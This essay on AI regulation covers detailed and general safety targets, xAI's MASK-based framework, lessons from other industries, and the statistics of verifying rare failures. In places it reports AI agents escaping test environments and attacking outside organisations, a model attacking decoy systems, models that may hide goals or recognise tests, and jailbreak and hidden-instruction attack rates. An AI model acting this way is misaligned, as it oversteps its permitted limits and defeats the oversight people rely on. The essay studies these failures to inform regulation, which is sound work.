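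A stronger reward for meeting a target encourages developers both to cheat and to shift effort toward what the target measures. Surprise inspections and heavy penalties work against cheating, but they do little about shifted effort, because a developer that shifts its effort breaks no rule and reports a true score.

### xAI's two numbers

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, set itself detailed targets of this kind by publishing a safety framework with two numerical conditions for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, in a test that xAI had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate on the public benchmark MASK also had to be below 1 in 2. The MASK limit was the framework's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

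*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. In one item, the model plays a San Diego Zoo marketing assistant assigned to persuade tourists to visit, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model is scored as lying when it holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure. A model that dodged every question would therefore have a dishonesty rate of zero.

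The sharpest criticism came in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argued that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which is little evidence of whether the model would pursue goals of its own. A model with hidden goals might behave honestly in tests so that its developer would deploy it. The post also called a 50 percent limit far too high, and warned that the score would become less informative the more xAI trained its models to improve it. This last point is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

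A developer can improve a MASK score with little effort. According to an online summary of *The MASK Benchmark*, adding an instruction to always be honest improved models' honesty by about 12 percent. xAI's framework describes a similar instruction in Grok's system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation. The instruction may well make Grok more honest in xAI's own app, but a business that writes its own system prompt could leave it out.

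At first, the limit was probably too loose to distort anything, because Grok 4 already met it with a rate of 43 percent. But the LessWrong post reports that about a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded the limit with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless judged the risk of losing control to be low, partly because the model was less capable than Grok 4. The post also quotes xAI's argument that few people would use a programming model as a general assistant. Either reason might be sensible, but the framework had made no exception for weaker or specialised models.

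The numbers also left more room for interpretation than they seemed to. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that the model had a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it did not, and the framework did not specify which mode counted. Nor did it specify which questions counted toward the biology limit. In xAI's tests of Grok 4.1, an automatic filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, but 20 percent when the questions came with text designed to trick it. The model might have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so it may have answered a smaller share. But a developer that could choose which questions to count would have little reason to work on the harder ones.

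Later results look more like the multitask model's prediction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, compared with between 46 and 49 percent for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The framework set no limit for AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out plainly malicious tasks, and the rate of harmful compliance there rose to 30 percent, from between 4 and 14 percent. Attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded 33 percent of the time, up from between 1 and 5 percent.

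This is weak evidence that xAI shifted effort toward the benchmark. xAI suggests that the model became more honest because it got better at following instructions, and says that the same improvement made it more likely to obey system prompts that encourage misuse. One change in training could therefore have improved the dishonesty rate and worsened the AgentHarm result without anyone at the company deciding to neglect AgentHarm. Whether or not xAI shifted its effort, a regulator that looked only at the dishonesty rate would have missed the decline on AgentHarm.

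### How the numbers disappeared

When xAI (2025) revised its framework in December to comply with California's SB 53, it kept both limits word for word. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and does not mention MASK. The company now assigns risks to tiers, adds a safety margin, and bases its final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. This wording is closer to the EU's Code of Practice, which the framework cites, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit.

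xAI also changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent on "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The card treats the result as an indicator for release decisions, not as a pass or a fail. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90 percent on the same test, almost three times as high, though still very low.

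The new marking fixes a flaw, since a model that plays a zoo's marketing assistant may be acting a part. Readers of the LessWrong post had made a similar complaint about the mammoth question. But the card's honesty results do not include a score under the old marking, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to less than 1 percent came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient marking. A developer that writes its own target, runs the test and revises both can improve its results without doing the work the target was meant to encourage.

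### When detailed targets distort less

In the multitask model, a detailed target can also help with unmeasured tasks. This happens when k in the formula is negative, which means that work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier. The two tasks are then complements, and a stronger reward for one produces more of both. For example, a developer that builds a good team of attackers to pass a test on cyberattacks can also use the team to look for other flaws. In the hours example, suppose that every measured hour also did the work of half an unmeasured hour. The 90/10 split would then give a safety level of about 70, against 61 for the even split. A regulator should therefore prefer tests that a developer can pass only by building skills and tools it can use elsewhere, and avoid tests that it can pass by memorising the answers.

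Unannounced tests prevent developers from limiting their effort to the times when they are being watched. Bevan and Hood reported that some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits, and they recommended making assessment less predictable. Europe drew a similar lesson from Volkswagen and began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. A surprise test for an AI model could use questions that the developer has never seen, whereas MASK has 1,000 public scenarios that anyone can train a model on. However, a model may recognise a test even when its developer had no warning.

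Rotating the tests also discourages a developer from shifting effort towards the work that is measured. Suppose the regulator in the hours example learned to measure both kinds of work but could check only one. If it required a score of 50 and tossed a coin to choose which kind to check after the developer had finished, an even split would always pass and a 90/10 split would fail half the time. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analysed a more general version in which only the agent knows which task is easier for it. They found that keeping the agent uncertain about how the principal will weigh the tasks leads to more balanced effort, though it also exposes the agent to more risk.

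Rotation also makes it hard for the regulator to compare this year's scores with last year's, and it works only for tasks that the regulator can measure at least some of the time. If the regulator has no way to check whether an engineer noticed that something looked odd, no schedule of tests will let it reward her for noticing.

A general duty can cover some of what the tests leave out, because it gives the regulator grounds to act against a developer that has passed every test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and recommends that AI regulation start mainly with broad principles, under close supervision, and become more specific as regulators learn. In the Volkswagen case, American law both set a numerical limit on emissions and banned devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. The cars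 had passed the official test for the limit, so the ban was important to the government's case. xAI did not combine its numbers with a broader duty, and its June 2026 framework replaced them with the company's own judgement.

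## Why do general targets lose force, and when do they hold?

A general target such as "keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptable" covers dangers that a list of tests leaves out, but someone has to decide what the target requires for a particular model. The developer decides first, because the developer knows the model and wants to release it. The target keeps its force only if someone else can overrule that decision.

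### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars call this a choice between "rules" and "standards". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. The content of a rule is decided before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, while the content of a standard is decided afterwards, as when a court rules on whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter, and a court applying a standard can reach a very detailed ruling. In practice, most general targets for AI are standards in his sense, since officials work out what they mean after a developer has built something.

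A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the regulator has to decide in advance what to require. But a standard takes more work to use, because each company must predict what the regulator will accept, and the regulator must then judge each case afresh. The more often a law will apply, the stronger the case for a rule. Millions of people drive every day, so it is worth working out a speed limit in advance.

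Suppose a rule on testing models for help with cyberattacks would cost $10 million to research and write, and $50,000 to apply to each new model. A general standard would cost $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each model. The two would cost the same after 20 models, which would take two years if five frontier developers each released two models a year. If testing methods changed so fast that the rule was out of date after one year, the standard would be cheaper, at $6 million against $10.5 million for the rule.

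On these numbers, a general target suits a handful of developers with fast-changing technology, but the $4.5 million it saves is tiny compared with the harm at stake. Under California's SB 53, damage of more than $1 billion counts as a catastrophe, and the rule would be worth its extra cost if it cut the chance of one such event by about half a percentage point. Which form leads to better decisions therefore matters much more than which is cheaper to draft.

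### When the developer moves first

Kaplow's analysis assumes that everyone knows what it costs to comply. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption. Their example is a bank regulator that does not know how much it would cost banks to hold more capital, but the model applies to any safety measure that costs a company money and benefits other people.

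Suppose a safeguard is worth $100 million to the public. It costs the developer $60 million if the work is easy and $150 million if it is hard, and only the developer knows which. The public therefore has a net gain of $40 million if the work is easy and a net loss of $50 million if it is hard. A regulator writing a rule in advance should require the safeguard only if it thinks the work is more than about 56 percent likely to be easy.

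A standard helps a regulator that knows less than the industry, because the regulator can wait and see what companies do. If there are many small companies, none can change the outcome alone, and the regulator can often learn from their behaviour how expensive the safeguard is.

A single large company can exploit the delay. Suppose adding the safeguard after the model is finished costs an extra $50 million. Even an easy safeguard would then cost $110 million, more than it is worth to the public, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits would not insist on it. A developer that foresees this will leave the safeguard out. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a strict standard may not be credible when late changes are expensive, and that the regulator would do better to set a rule first in that case.

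Frontier AI is closer to the single company than to the crowd of small ones. Some of its safeguards are also hard to add late. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data fairly easily before training, but may have to retrain its AI system to do so afterwards. General targets therefore suit safeguards that a developer can add at any time, such as filters on users' requests, better than those it must build in from the start. But the model assumes that the regulator can see whether a company has taken the safety measure, which is often the hardest part in AI.

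### How a duty gets weaker

Suppose a law requires developers to test thoroughly for dangerous hacking abilities before they release a model. The leading company spends eight weeks testing. A rival that has fallen behind spends four and explains that its automated tests are faster. Nothing happens to the rival, so the leader also cuts its testing to four weeks. A third company then cites both as evidence of normal industry practice and spends three.

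Each company can defend its reading. To overrule one of them, the regulator would have to show that longer testing would have found something, but nobody ran the tests that would provide the evidence. The developer has the model, the staff who know how to test it and the records of what they tried. Unless a visible disaster follows, the regulator will struggle to prove that three weeks of testing were too few, even if it would have preferred eight.

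Vague goals also let developers choose among technical definitions. Guha and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several technical interpretations that can conflict. A company can adopt the one its system already meets. "Safe" is at least as flexible, since it could refer to how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it, or how much harm users do with it.

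Companies' own safety frameworks have weakened in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June 2026, xAI replaced the two numerical limits in its framework with an overall judgement.

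There is a reasonable argument for this change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. But the new condition makes Anthropic's duty to pause depend on something its competitors control. A pause is most likely to matter when several companies are racing to build a dangerous ability, which is also when none of them is likely to have a significant lead. If every company adopted the same condition, each could correctly say that it had no obligation to stop.

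These changes were to published documents, so outsiders could at least see them. A developer can also keep the wording and apply it less strictly. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company that finds one inconvenient can probably rewrite it and comply with the new version.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand tried general targets across its building industry. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive standards with a code based on how buildings should perform, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government hoped to improve the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in construction. According to the trade magazine *Building*, construction companies had lobbied hard for the change to cut costs and red tape.

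Builders put up about 89,000 leaky homes between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes, according to Building. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that puts the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats that as the lowest estimate, equal to about 6 percent of New Zealand's annual output. The highest estimate, $33 billion or 18 percent of output, assumes that 110,000 homes would cost an average of $300,000 to repair or replace. Neither figure includes the harm to people's health.

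A target can fail like this even when everyone agrees on the goal. Builders, buyers and officials all agree that houses should keep out the rain, but nobody can easily tell when a house is finished whether its walls will stay dry for decades. Builders who save money with a new method benefit immediately, and others copy them before the first walls start to rot. By the time the results are clear, thousands of homes have the same defect.

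AI developers may face a shorter delay before some faults appear, because millions of people can start using a model within days. But rare or deliberately caused failures may stay hidden much longer. Frontier developers also use broadly similar methods, so one mistaken belief about what makes a model safe could affect all of them at once.

In 2004, New Zealand replaced the system with one that was more conservative but still based on performance, rather than returning to its old rules, according to the thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. The government evidently thought the general goals were worth keeping if officials checked more carefully how builders planned to meet them. Zuccollo and Hensen report that reviews of the crisis blamed the performance-based law itself, but the reform suggests that loose supervision was at least part of the problem.

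### What gives a principle force

In the 2000s, financial regulators in Britain relied heavily on general targets, which they called principles. The legal scholar Julia Black (2008) compared them with more detailed rules. A rule might require a firm to carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. The firm could avoid the rule by combining small orders into a large one, and the rule would also apply when a customer would be better off if the firm took longer. A principle that the firm must treat its customers fairly has neither flaw, but the firm and the regulator may disagree about what is fair.

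Black argues that a law's wording alone does not determine how predictable it is. A short principle that everyone reads the same way can be more predictable than a long, precise rulebook, which has more gaps and more conflicts between its parts. She cites a comparison of the accounting requirements behind the scandal at Enron, an American energy company, with their British equivalents. The principles and rules in the two countries were almost identical, but people applied them differently.

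A principle can cover conduct that no rule-writer foresaw. Five traders in Citigroup's London office built a program that placed sell orders for a German government bond on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted markets for days but broke no specific rule. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied on two principles requiring firms to act with due care and manage their risks properly. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up its £9.96 million profit.

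The FSA had two advantages that an AI regulator may lack: everyone could see the harm, and the trading records showed exactly who had done what. It also acted after the event, as California did when it sued OpenAI. The fine was small. If a firm expected to lose £4 million when caught and keep £9.96 million when not, the trade would make money on average unless the chance of being caught was above 71 percent, leaving aside damage to the firm's reputation.

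Harsher punishment brings a different problem, because a company that must interpret a principle for itself always risks reading it differently from the regulator. Black argues that if the regulator punishes every such mistake, companies will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into a rulebook. But if the regulator never punishes anyone, careless companies will ignore it. She therefore favours negotiating first and moving to heavier sanctions if a company still does not comply. This works best with companies that understand their duties and mean to fulfil them. A simple rule is more effective for companies that do neither, because an inspector can just tell them what to do.

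Negotiation takes a lot of work. To apply the principle that firms must treat customers fairly, the FSA set six goals, published examples of good and bad practice, and examined how firms designed, sold and supported their products. This was more intrusive than ordinary inspection, although critics often call principles light regulation. Black wrote before anyone knew whether this work had reduced mis-selling.

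Black also concludes, in the abstract of *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (2008), that principles can help a regulator and an industry trust each other but will not work unless some trust already exists. The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation soon afterwards. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, notes that detailed rules did not do much better. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that more detailed rules would have made Britain safer, but it shows that a regulator can talk to banks constantly and still miss the danger.

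### The model OpenAI held back

A company can also hold itself to a general standard. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law set a threshold for this, and the company gave up a product launch in a very competitive market.

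The decision is evidence that general targets do not always give way to commercial pressure. But it came two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when a similar failure would have been especially damaging. The company's standard and its fear of a second incident both favored delay, so it is unclear whether the standard would have been enough without the recent attack. It is also easier for outsiders to learn about releases that a company stops than about doubtful ones it allows.

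Anthropic's change concerned a promise to pause all development, which would have required the company to fall behind its rivals for an unknown time. Holding back one model was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI, which also had a specific test result to act on. A general duty is probably easier to keep when a company can satisfy it by fixing or delaying a single product.

### The case for starting general

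Schuett and colleagues knew about most of these weaknesses when they recommended in 2024 that governments begin with broad, closely supervised principles and add detail later. They also urged governments to build expertise quickly. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as what information developers must report. Others, such as preventing misuse, should stay general because the best techniques keep changing.

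Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that more detailed rules might be better if some are wrong. Some of the assumptions have held up better than others since 2024.

| Assumption | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still true: AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true of security, where the EU Code already names specific measures |
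| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Partly true, but outsiders have built important tests |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, as the weaker company frameworks suggest |
| Regulators have little expertise and information | Still broadly true, with progress in some places |
| Regulators can judge practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
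| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Still true: California's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |

Governments have gained expertise since 2024, but often not in the bodies that enforce the law. Britain's AI Security Institute has experts but cannot compel companies to cooperate. California's Attorney General can sue companies but does not routinely inspect them. The European Commission has stronger powers than either. For a general target to hold, the enforcer needs its own experts, or at least an arrangement that makes it listen to experts elsewhere.

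The argument that developers lead on safety practice is based on their resources. Schuett and colleagues point out that the companies employ many of the best safety researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. Companies still have these advantages, but they do not invent everything themselves. Outsiders helped create both of the tests in xAI's first framework. Companies also do not always use what they know. Isolating a dangerous program during a test is an old idea in computer security, yet in 2026 agents from two leading developers escaped their test environments.

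The recommendation appeals mainly because judging a company's safety work seems much easier than specifying it. It often is, but a regulator usually sees only the developer's description rather than the work itself, and that description can be incomplete, as Boeing's was for the 737 MAX. Judging is more likely to be easier if officials can test the model and question the engineers. Schuett and colleagues even suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

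Laws have so far followed only part of the advice from Schuett and colleagues. California and New York adopted general duties to write and follow a safety framework, but without the close supervision that the advice paired with them. Critics who blame weak results on general targets are therefore partly judging a version that Schuett and colleagues did not recommend.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules that the regulator's own experts wrote and becoming more general later. Schuett and colleagues think this order might suit AI if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could develop new ones equally well, and if legal certainty were a high priority. They did not think it suited AI in 2024. For a few measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, the first condition now looks nearly met.

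### Weak rules for downstream firms

The target discussed so far applies to the company that trains the model, but a government might prefer to regulate the firms that adapt it for a particular use, such as a company that turns it into a medical chatbot. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that a weak requirement placed only on these firms can make the final product less safe.

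In the simplest version, the developer does some safety work first and the downstream firm then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety work it does, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it equally, the model's formulas give these results:

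| Minimum for developer | Minimum for final product | Developer's work | Downstream work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Setting a minimum of 0.40 reduces final safety by a fifth, to 0.40. The downstream firm must now meet the minimum whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop doing safety work and leave the firm to pay for it. The firm still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market.

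A much stricter minimum of 1.00 for the final product raises safety, but the developer takes nearly all the benefit and the downstream firm makes no profit. If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 0.50, safety is just as high and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each company wanted the other to do more work from the start, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so until the law made it binding.

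Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the simple game where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum of this kind backfires. However, the game assumes that safety is a single number, that customers reward it, and that the regulator can measure it and enforce the minimum perfectly. If customers did not reward safety, the developer would do no safety work, so a weak minimum could not reduce it.

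The result matters for general targets because a vague duty can easily become a weak minimum. If a law only requires hospitals to use AI "responsibly", and hospitals settle on a modest set of checks, developers may leave more of the safety work to the hospitals. The EU and American state laws on frontier AI avoid the worst case by placing duties on the developer. But if those duties become weak, the developer is in much the same position as if it had none.

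### Making a general target stricter over time

A regulator that starts with a general target can add detail as it learns, most quickly by publishing guidance. If the law requires thorough testing, the regulator might say that it normally expects attacks by skilled outsiders, a record of every method they tried, and new tests after any major change to the model. A developer could still use a different approach if it explained why that approach was as good. Black recommends a similar combination of general principles, supplemented by detailed rules where they help.

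Decisions about individual companies also add detail to a standard. Once a regulator has publicly rejected three weeks of testing for one model, other developers know that three weeks is risky. Such decisions make the standard easier to apply and gradually move it closer to a rule. But with only five developers there will be few decisions, and the others learn very little from a settlement if its reasons are kept secret. The regulator should therefore explain its decisions even when it approves what a company did.

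A law can also tie the duty to the "state of the art", as the EU's AI Act does for testing. The requirement then rises whenever methods improve, without a new law. However, if the state of the art means what most companies currently do, the requirement will fall when they all cut back. Even if it means the best available practice, a leading company has a reason to hold back, since whatever it does this year may become compulsory next year. Kotowski and colleagues describe the same incentive for any company large enough to influence a standard. The clause works better if university researchers, government institutes and smaller testing groups can also advance the state of the art, because they do not have to pay to meet the requirement.

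Lawmakers can also set a date for reviewing the target, so that they don't have to wait for a disaster to change it. New Zealand's building code was in force for about eleven years before the new system replaced it, while builders repeated the same mistakes. AI methods change quickly, so a review every year or two would suit AI better. Developers would need to know about stricter requirements early enough to build them into the next model. If a regulator announces the requirements after training, developers will again say that it is too late and too expensive to comply.

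## When can a regulator verify that a target has been met?

A regulator can enforce a target, detailed or general, only if it can check whether a developer has met it. The most familiar method is to run many tests and count the failures. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is, and for rare failures it is weaker than most people expect.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model gives dangerous help with some unknown probability p each time someone asks for it. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model refuses n requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A regulator that wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 percent of the time:

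(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5 percent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of death is below about 1 percent. For the same confidence, a regulator needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer can run that many tests fairly easily, because it can run many copies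 of a model at once. Marking the answers is harder, and if the marker overlooks half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of tests.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many models that meet the target. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 requests, a model that fails once in 2,000 is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model would have to be nearly 60 times safer than the limit. The regulator can be fairer by running more tests and allowing some failures. With 30,000 tests and up to 20 failures allowed, a model exactly at the limit passes less than 4 percent of the time, and a model that is twice as safe passes about 92 percent of the time.

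### One failure in a billion hours

Verifying the levels of safety that aviation expects is infeasible through testing alone. A common goal for the most critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that goal only with tests, engineers would need about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli worked through the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 computers at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

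Engineers have tried to get around this problem by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would produce. If two versions really failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years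 of testing would probably not reveal it.

AI developers face the same problem when they combine safeguards. Suppose a model's refusals fail against 1 attack in 100, and a separate filter also misses 1 in 100. Together they let through 1 in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if the same disguised attacks get past both. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the individual figures, but the regulator would need about 30,000 such tests of the two working together to support the figure of 1 in 10,000.

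AI testers have one advantage over testers of flight software, which is that some dangerous situations for an AI system are rare in use and quick to simulate. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its software has to be almost perfect on each one. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. But the calculation assumes realistic tests, so AI testers have to make their simulations realistic. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest levels of software reliability can be scientifically justified.

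### Why the bound fails against attackers

The formula 3/n assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. This is reasonable for a flight computer, since passengers don't search for inputs that would crash it. The assumption fails for a model when people search for prompts that will get it to help them build a weapon.

Suppose a safeguard fails on one phrasing in a billion. A regulator that tries 30,000 random phrasings has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of finding a failure. An attacker who changes the wording a little at a time, keeping whatever gets closer to an answer, might find one in an afternoon. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing and post it online, so that anyone who reads the post can get past the safeguard almost every time. The regulator's bound on the failure rate would still be correct for random requests, but it wouldn't limit how often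 these attacks succeed.

Testing a model on known attacks is better than testing it on random requests, but it has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. This is good evidence that Astra's own refusals are stronger than Sol's. It does not show how many determined attackers would succeed, because they can invent new jailbreaks and would also have to get past the filters and monitoring around the model.

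A regulator could count attackers instead of requests. If 30 independent teams each spent 100 hours on a model and none got through, the chance that another such team would succeed would probably be below 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 teams. The teams would have to be as skilled as the attackers the regulator is worried about, and the result would be out of date as soon as someone published a better attack.

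The formula can also fail when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Zero attacks in 30 tests would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1 percent. Both upper bounds would be too low if the model recognised the decoys and behaved worse elsewhere.

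### Two failing models that pass together

Some rules are hard to enforce even without attackers. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can keep every failing developer out of a market while letting every passing one in. They assume the regulator has only "black-box" access, meaning it sees a system's answers but not how the system works.

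In the model, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much a company may earn, up to a cap, based on its test results. The company uses what it knows about its own system to pick the licence it expects to earn the most from, and stays out if it expects none to cover the fee.

Suppose a developer must pay a $15 million fee to have its model tested, and a licence earns it $250 million if the model passes and nothing if it fails. A bad model with a 10 percent chance of passing would earn $25 million on average, so its developer would enter. With a 5 percent chance it would earn $12.5 million, and the developer would stay out. To keep bad models out, their chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the licence's earnings, which is 6 percent here. The test has to be more accurate when a licence earns more. If it earned $10 billion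 and the fee stayed the same, the limit would be 0.15 percent.

An ordinary test with a fixed error rate does not account for a developer's incentive to keep trying. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer may submit many poor models and wait for one to pass by chance. If each model has a 5 percent chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one pass.

A system's evidence distribution is the pattern of results it would produce if testing went on forever, such as errors on 20 percent of one kind of task and 2 percent of another. The main theorem states that a regulator can sort developers perfectly if and only if the set of failing evidence distributions is convex and closed.

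- **Convex** means that any mixture of two failing distributions also fails. On a graph, a straight line between two failing points never leaves the failing region.
- **Closed** means that the failing region includes its own edge. If failing distributions can get as close as you like to some point, that point fails too.

Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 12 percent on each of two families of tasks, such as medical and legal questions. A system with exactly 12 percent fails, so the failing region is closed. (A rule that allowed exactly 12 percent would break this condition.) But the region is not convex, as two models show:

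| System | Medical errors | Legal errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 2% | Fails |
| Model B | 2% | 20% | Fails |
| Half of all queries to each, at random | 11% | 11% | Passes |

No licence can admit the mixed system, which passes, and also keep out models A and B, which fail. A company's expected earnings from a licence are an average over its possible results, so the mixed system's expected earnings are halfway between those of A and B. If a licence gives the mixed system $16 million on average, it must give at least one of the failing models $16 million or more on average, which covers the $15 million fee.

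If the failing region is convex and closed, the regulator can draw a straight boundary (or its equivalent in more dimensions) between any passing distribution and all the failing ones. It can then write a licence that pays for results on the passing side. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that the two conditions are enough.

The problem is less serious if the regulator can base a licence on a large batch of answers instead of a single result. In every large batch, the mixed system would make about 11 percent errors in each family, while A and B would each do badly in one family, so the regulator could tell the three systems apart. The theorem still applies if the whole batch counts as one piece of evidence, but a mixture then means tossing a coin once to decide whether A or B takes the entire test. That never produces 11 percent errors in both families. The theorem is therefore a stronger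 argument against paying or fining developers answer by answer than against checklists in general.

### Is mixing models a way of cheating?

Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way to get round a rule without improving the underlying models. But for a user who only wants a correct answer, the mixed system does meet the target, because the chance of an error is 11 percent on either kind of question. A company could cut both error rates to 2 percent by sending medical questions to model B and legal questions to model A, and it would be odd for a regulator to ban that.

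Mixing models looks more like evasion when the regulator uses a test to check whether a developer has removed a dangerous flaw. If the "errors" are instructions for making a weapon, for example, mixing leaves both flaws in place, and a user can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker model. The company might also pass the test with both models and later drop one to save money. The regulator must decide whether its target applies to the service as a whole or to every model inside it. If it chooses every model, black-box access is not enough, because the regulator needs to know which model gave each answer.

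Checklists are prone to this problem because a developer fails if it fails any one item. The failing region for the whole list is the union of the items' failing regions, which is usually not convex even when each of those regions is. xAI's first safety framework was a checklist, with one limit on dangerous answers and another on dishonesty. A rule that let a developer pass by meeting any one of several limits would avoid the problem, but it would protect people poorly.

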